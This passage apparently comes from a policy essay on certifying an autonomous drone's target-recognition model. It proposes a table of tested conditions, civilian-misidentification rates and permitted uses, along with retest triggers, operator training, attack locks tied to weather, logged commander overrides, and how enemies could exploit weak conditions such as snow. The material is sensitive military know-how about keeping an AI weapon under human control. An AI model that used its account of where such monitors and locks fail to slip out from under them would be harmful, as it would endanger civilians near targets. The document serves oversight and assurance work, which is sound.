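| Fog, day | 70 | 93% (84–97%) | 2 of 30 | Attack only after operator confirms target |
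| Snow, day | 60 | 30% (20–43%) | 9 of 25 | Search only |
| Snow, dusk | 0 | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | Search only |
| Night, any weather | 0 | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | None |
| View from overhead | 0 | NOT TESTED | NOT TESTED | None |

The page would also state what requires a new test:

- The developer retrains or compresses the model, or the army changes the camera.
- A unit wants to use the drone in a condition that is not on the page, or for a different task.
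- The enemy adopts a new kind of camouflage or decoy.
- Mission recordings show more civilian vehicles labelled as carriers than the tests would lead one to expect.
- Twelve months have passed since the last test.

This table is close to the model card that the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 already requires, but it adds rows for untested conditions and states the permitted uses. It could also serve as the summary of an assurance case, with the retest conditions defining when the evidence is no longer valid.

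The column on civilian vehicles matters most to people near the target. Even on clear days, with one error in 250, the true error rate could still be about 2 percent, so the operator still needs to be able to stop the attack. The page should also give the number of separate flights, because the intervals in the table are valid only if the images are independent.

The permitted uses follow what the Department of Defense calls task-based certification. Armed forces qualify a new pilot for simple tasks first and add harder ones later. They could approve an autonomous system in the same way and withhold approval for any task where the evidence is too weak. The drone could then enter service for use on clear days while winter trials continue.

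A different task is a trigger because soldiers find new uses for their equipment. For example, American crews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. People guided that bomb and could adapt to the new use. When software has to adapt instead, the guidebook expects that testers will have to show that the new use works.

### Getting the page to the operator

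The Patriot findings never reached the crews' training, so publishing a page is not enough. The Department of Defense recommends bringing operators into simulations while testing is still under way, so that operators learn which data the system relies on. Drone training could include snowy scenes that the model gets wrong as well as ones it gets right. Instructors could then present 20 missions, ten of them outside the permitted uses, and count how many of the ten each trainee declines. This would test whether trainees can apply the limits, which is more useful than a signature confirming that they read the page.

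An operator with eight seconds to stop an attack has no time to consult a table, so most of the restriction has to take effect before launch. The planning software could compare the forecast with the page and block the drone from being armed for a snowy valley. If snow began during the flight, the monitor would lock the attack function and the display would show "Snow: search only". In the minibus case, this lock would have prevented the drone from starting the attack.

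### Costs and limits

To show a failure rate below 1 percent in each of the nine flights in the plan, testers would have to repeat each one 300 times without a failure, which would take 135 days at 20 flights a day. Covering all 81 combinations would take 24,300 trials and more than three years, and the developer would have replaced the software by then. Testers therefore have to concentrate on conditions that are both likely and dangerous, and accept wide confidence intervals elsewhere. Simulations and monitors also need specialists, whom a downsized test office may not have. The page itself takes little work, because most of its figures come from data the testers already have.

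A page that lists the drones' weaknesses is valuable to an enemy. Even if the army gives units only the column of permitted uses, an enemy who notices that the drones never attack in snow can infer that they work poorly in it. Commanders could partly hide the pattern by using other weapons in snow. Keeping the restriction from operators would not hide the weakness for long, because they would use the drones in snow and the enemy would see them miss.

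An enemy who adapts also undermines the 3/n rule, which assumes that future missions resemble the trials. An opponent who learns that the system is weak in snow will move in snow, so the system's result in its worst condition is a better guide than its average. Adversarial tests help to find that condition, but the Department of Defense cautions that they rest on assumptions about the enemy's behaviour that may be wrong.

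Users may also ignore the warnings. In a northern winter, half of all flights might trigger one, and most of those would end without harm, so crews would soon learn to dismiss it. Warnings work better if they are rare and change what the system can do, for example by locking the attack function, which is harder to ignore than a line of text.

A lock can also get people killed, for example if a unit is about to be overrun in a snowstorm and has no other weapon. A commander should be able to override it after seeing the figure for snow, and the system should record who did so and why. If commanders override the lock in 40 of 100 snowy missions, either the restriction is too strict or they are taking a risk that somebody needs to discuss with them. In both cases, the recordings from those 40 missions would provide evidence about how the system performs in snow, which the test range did not provide.
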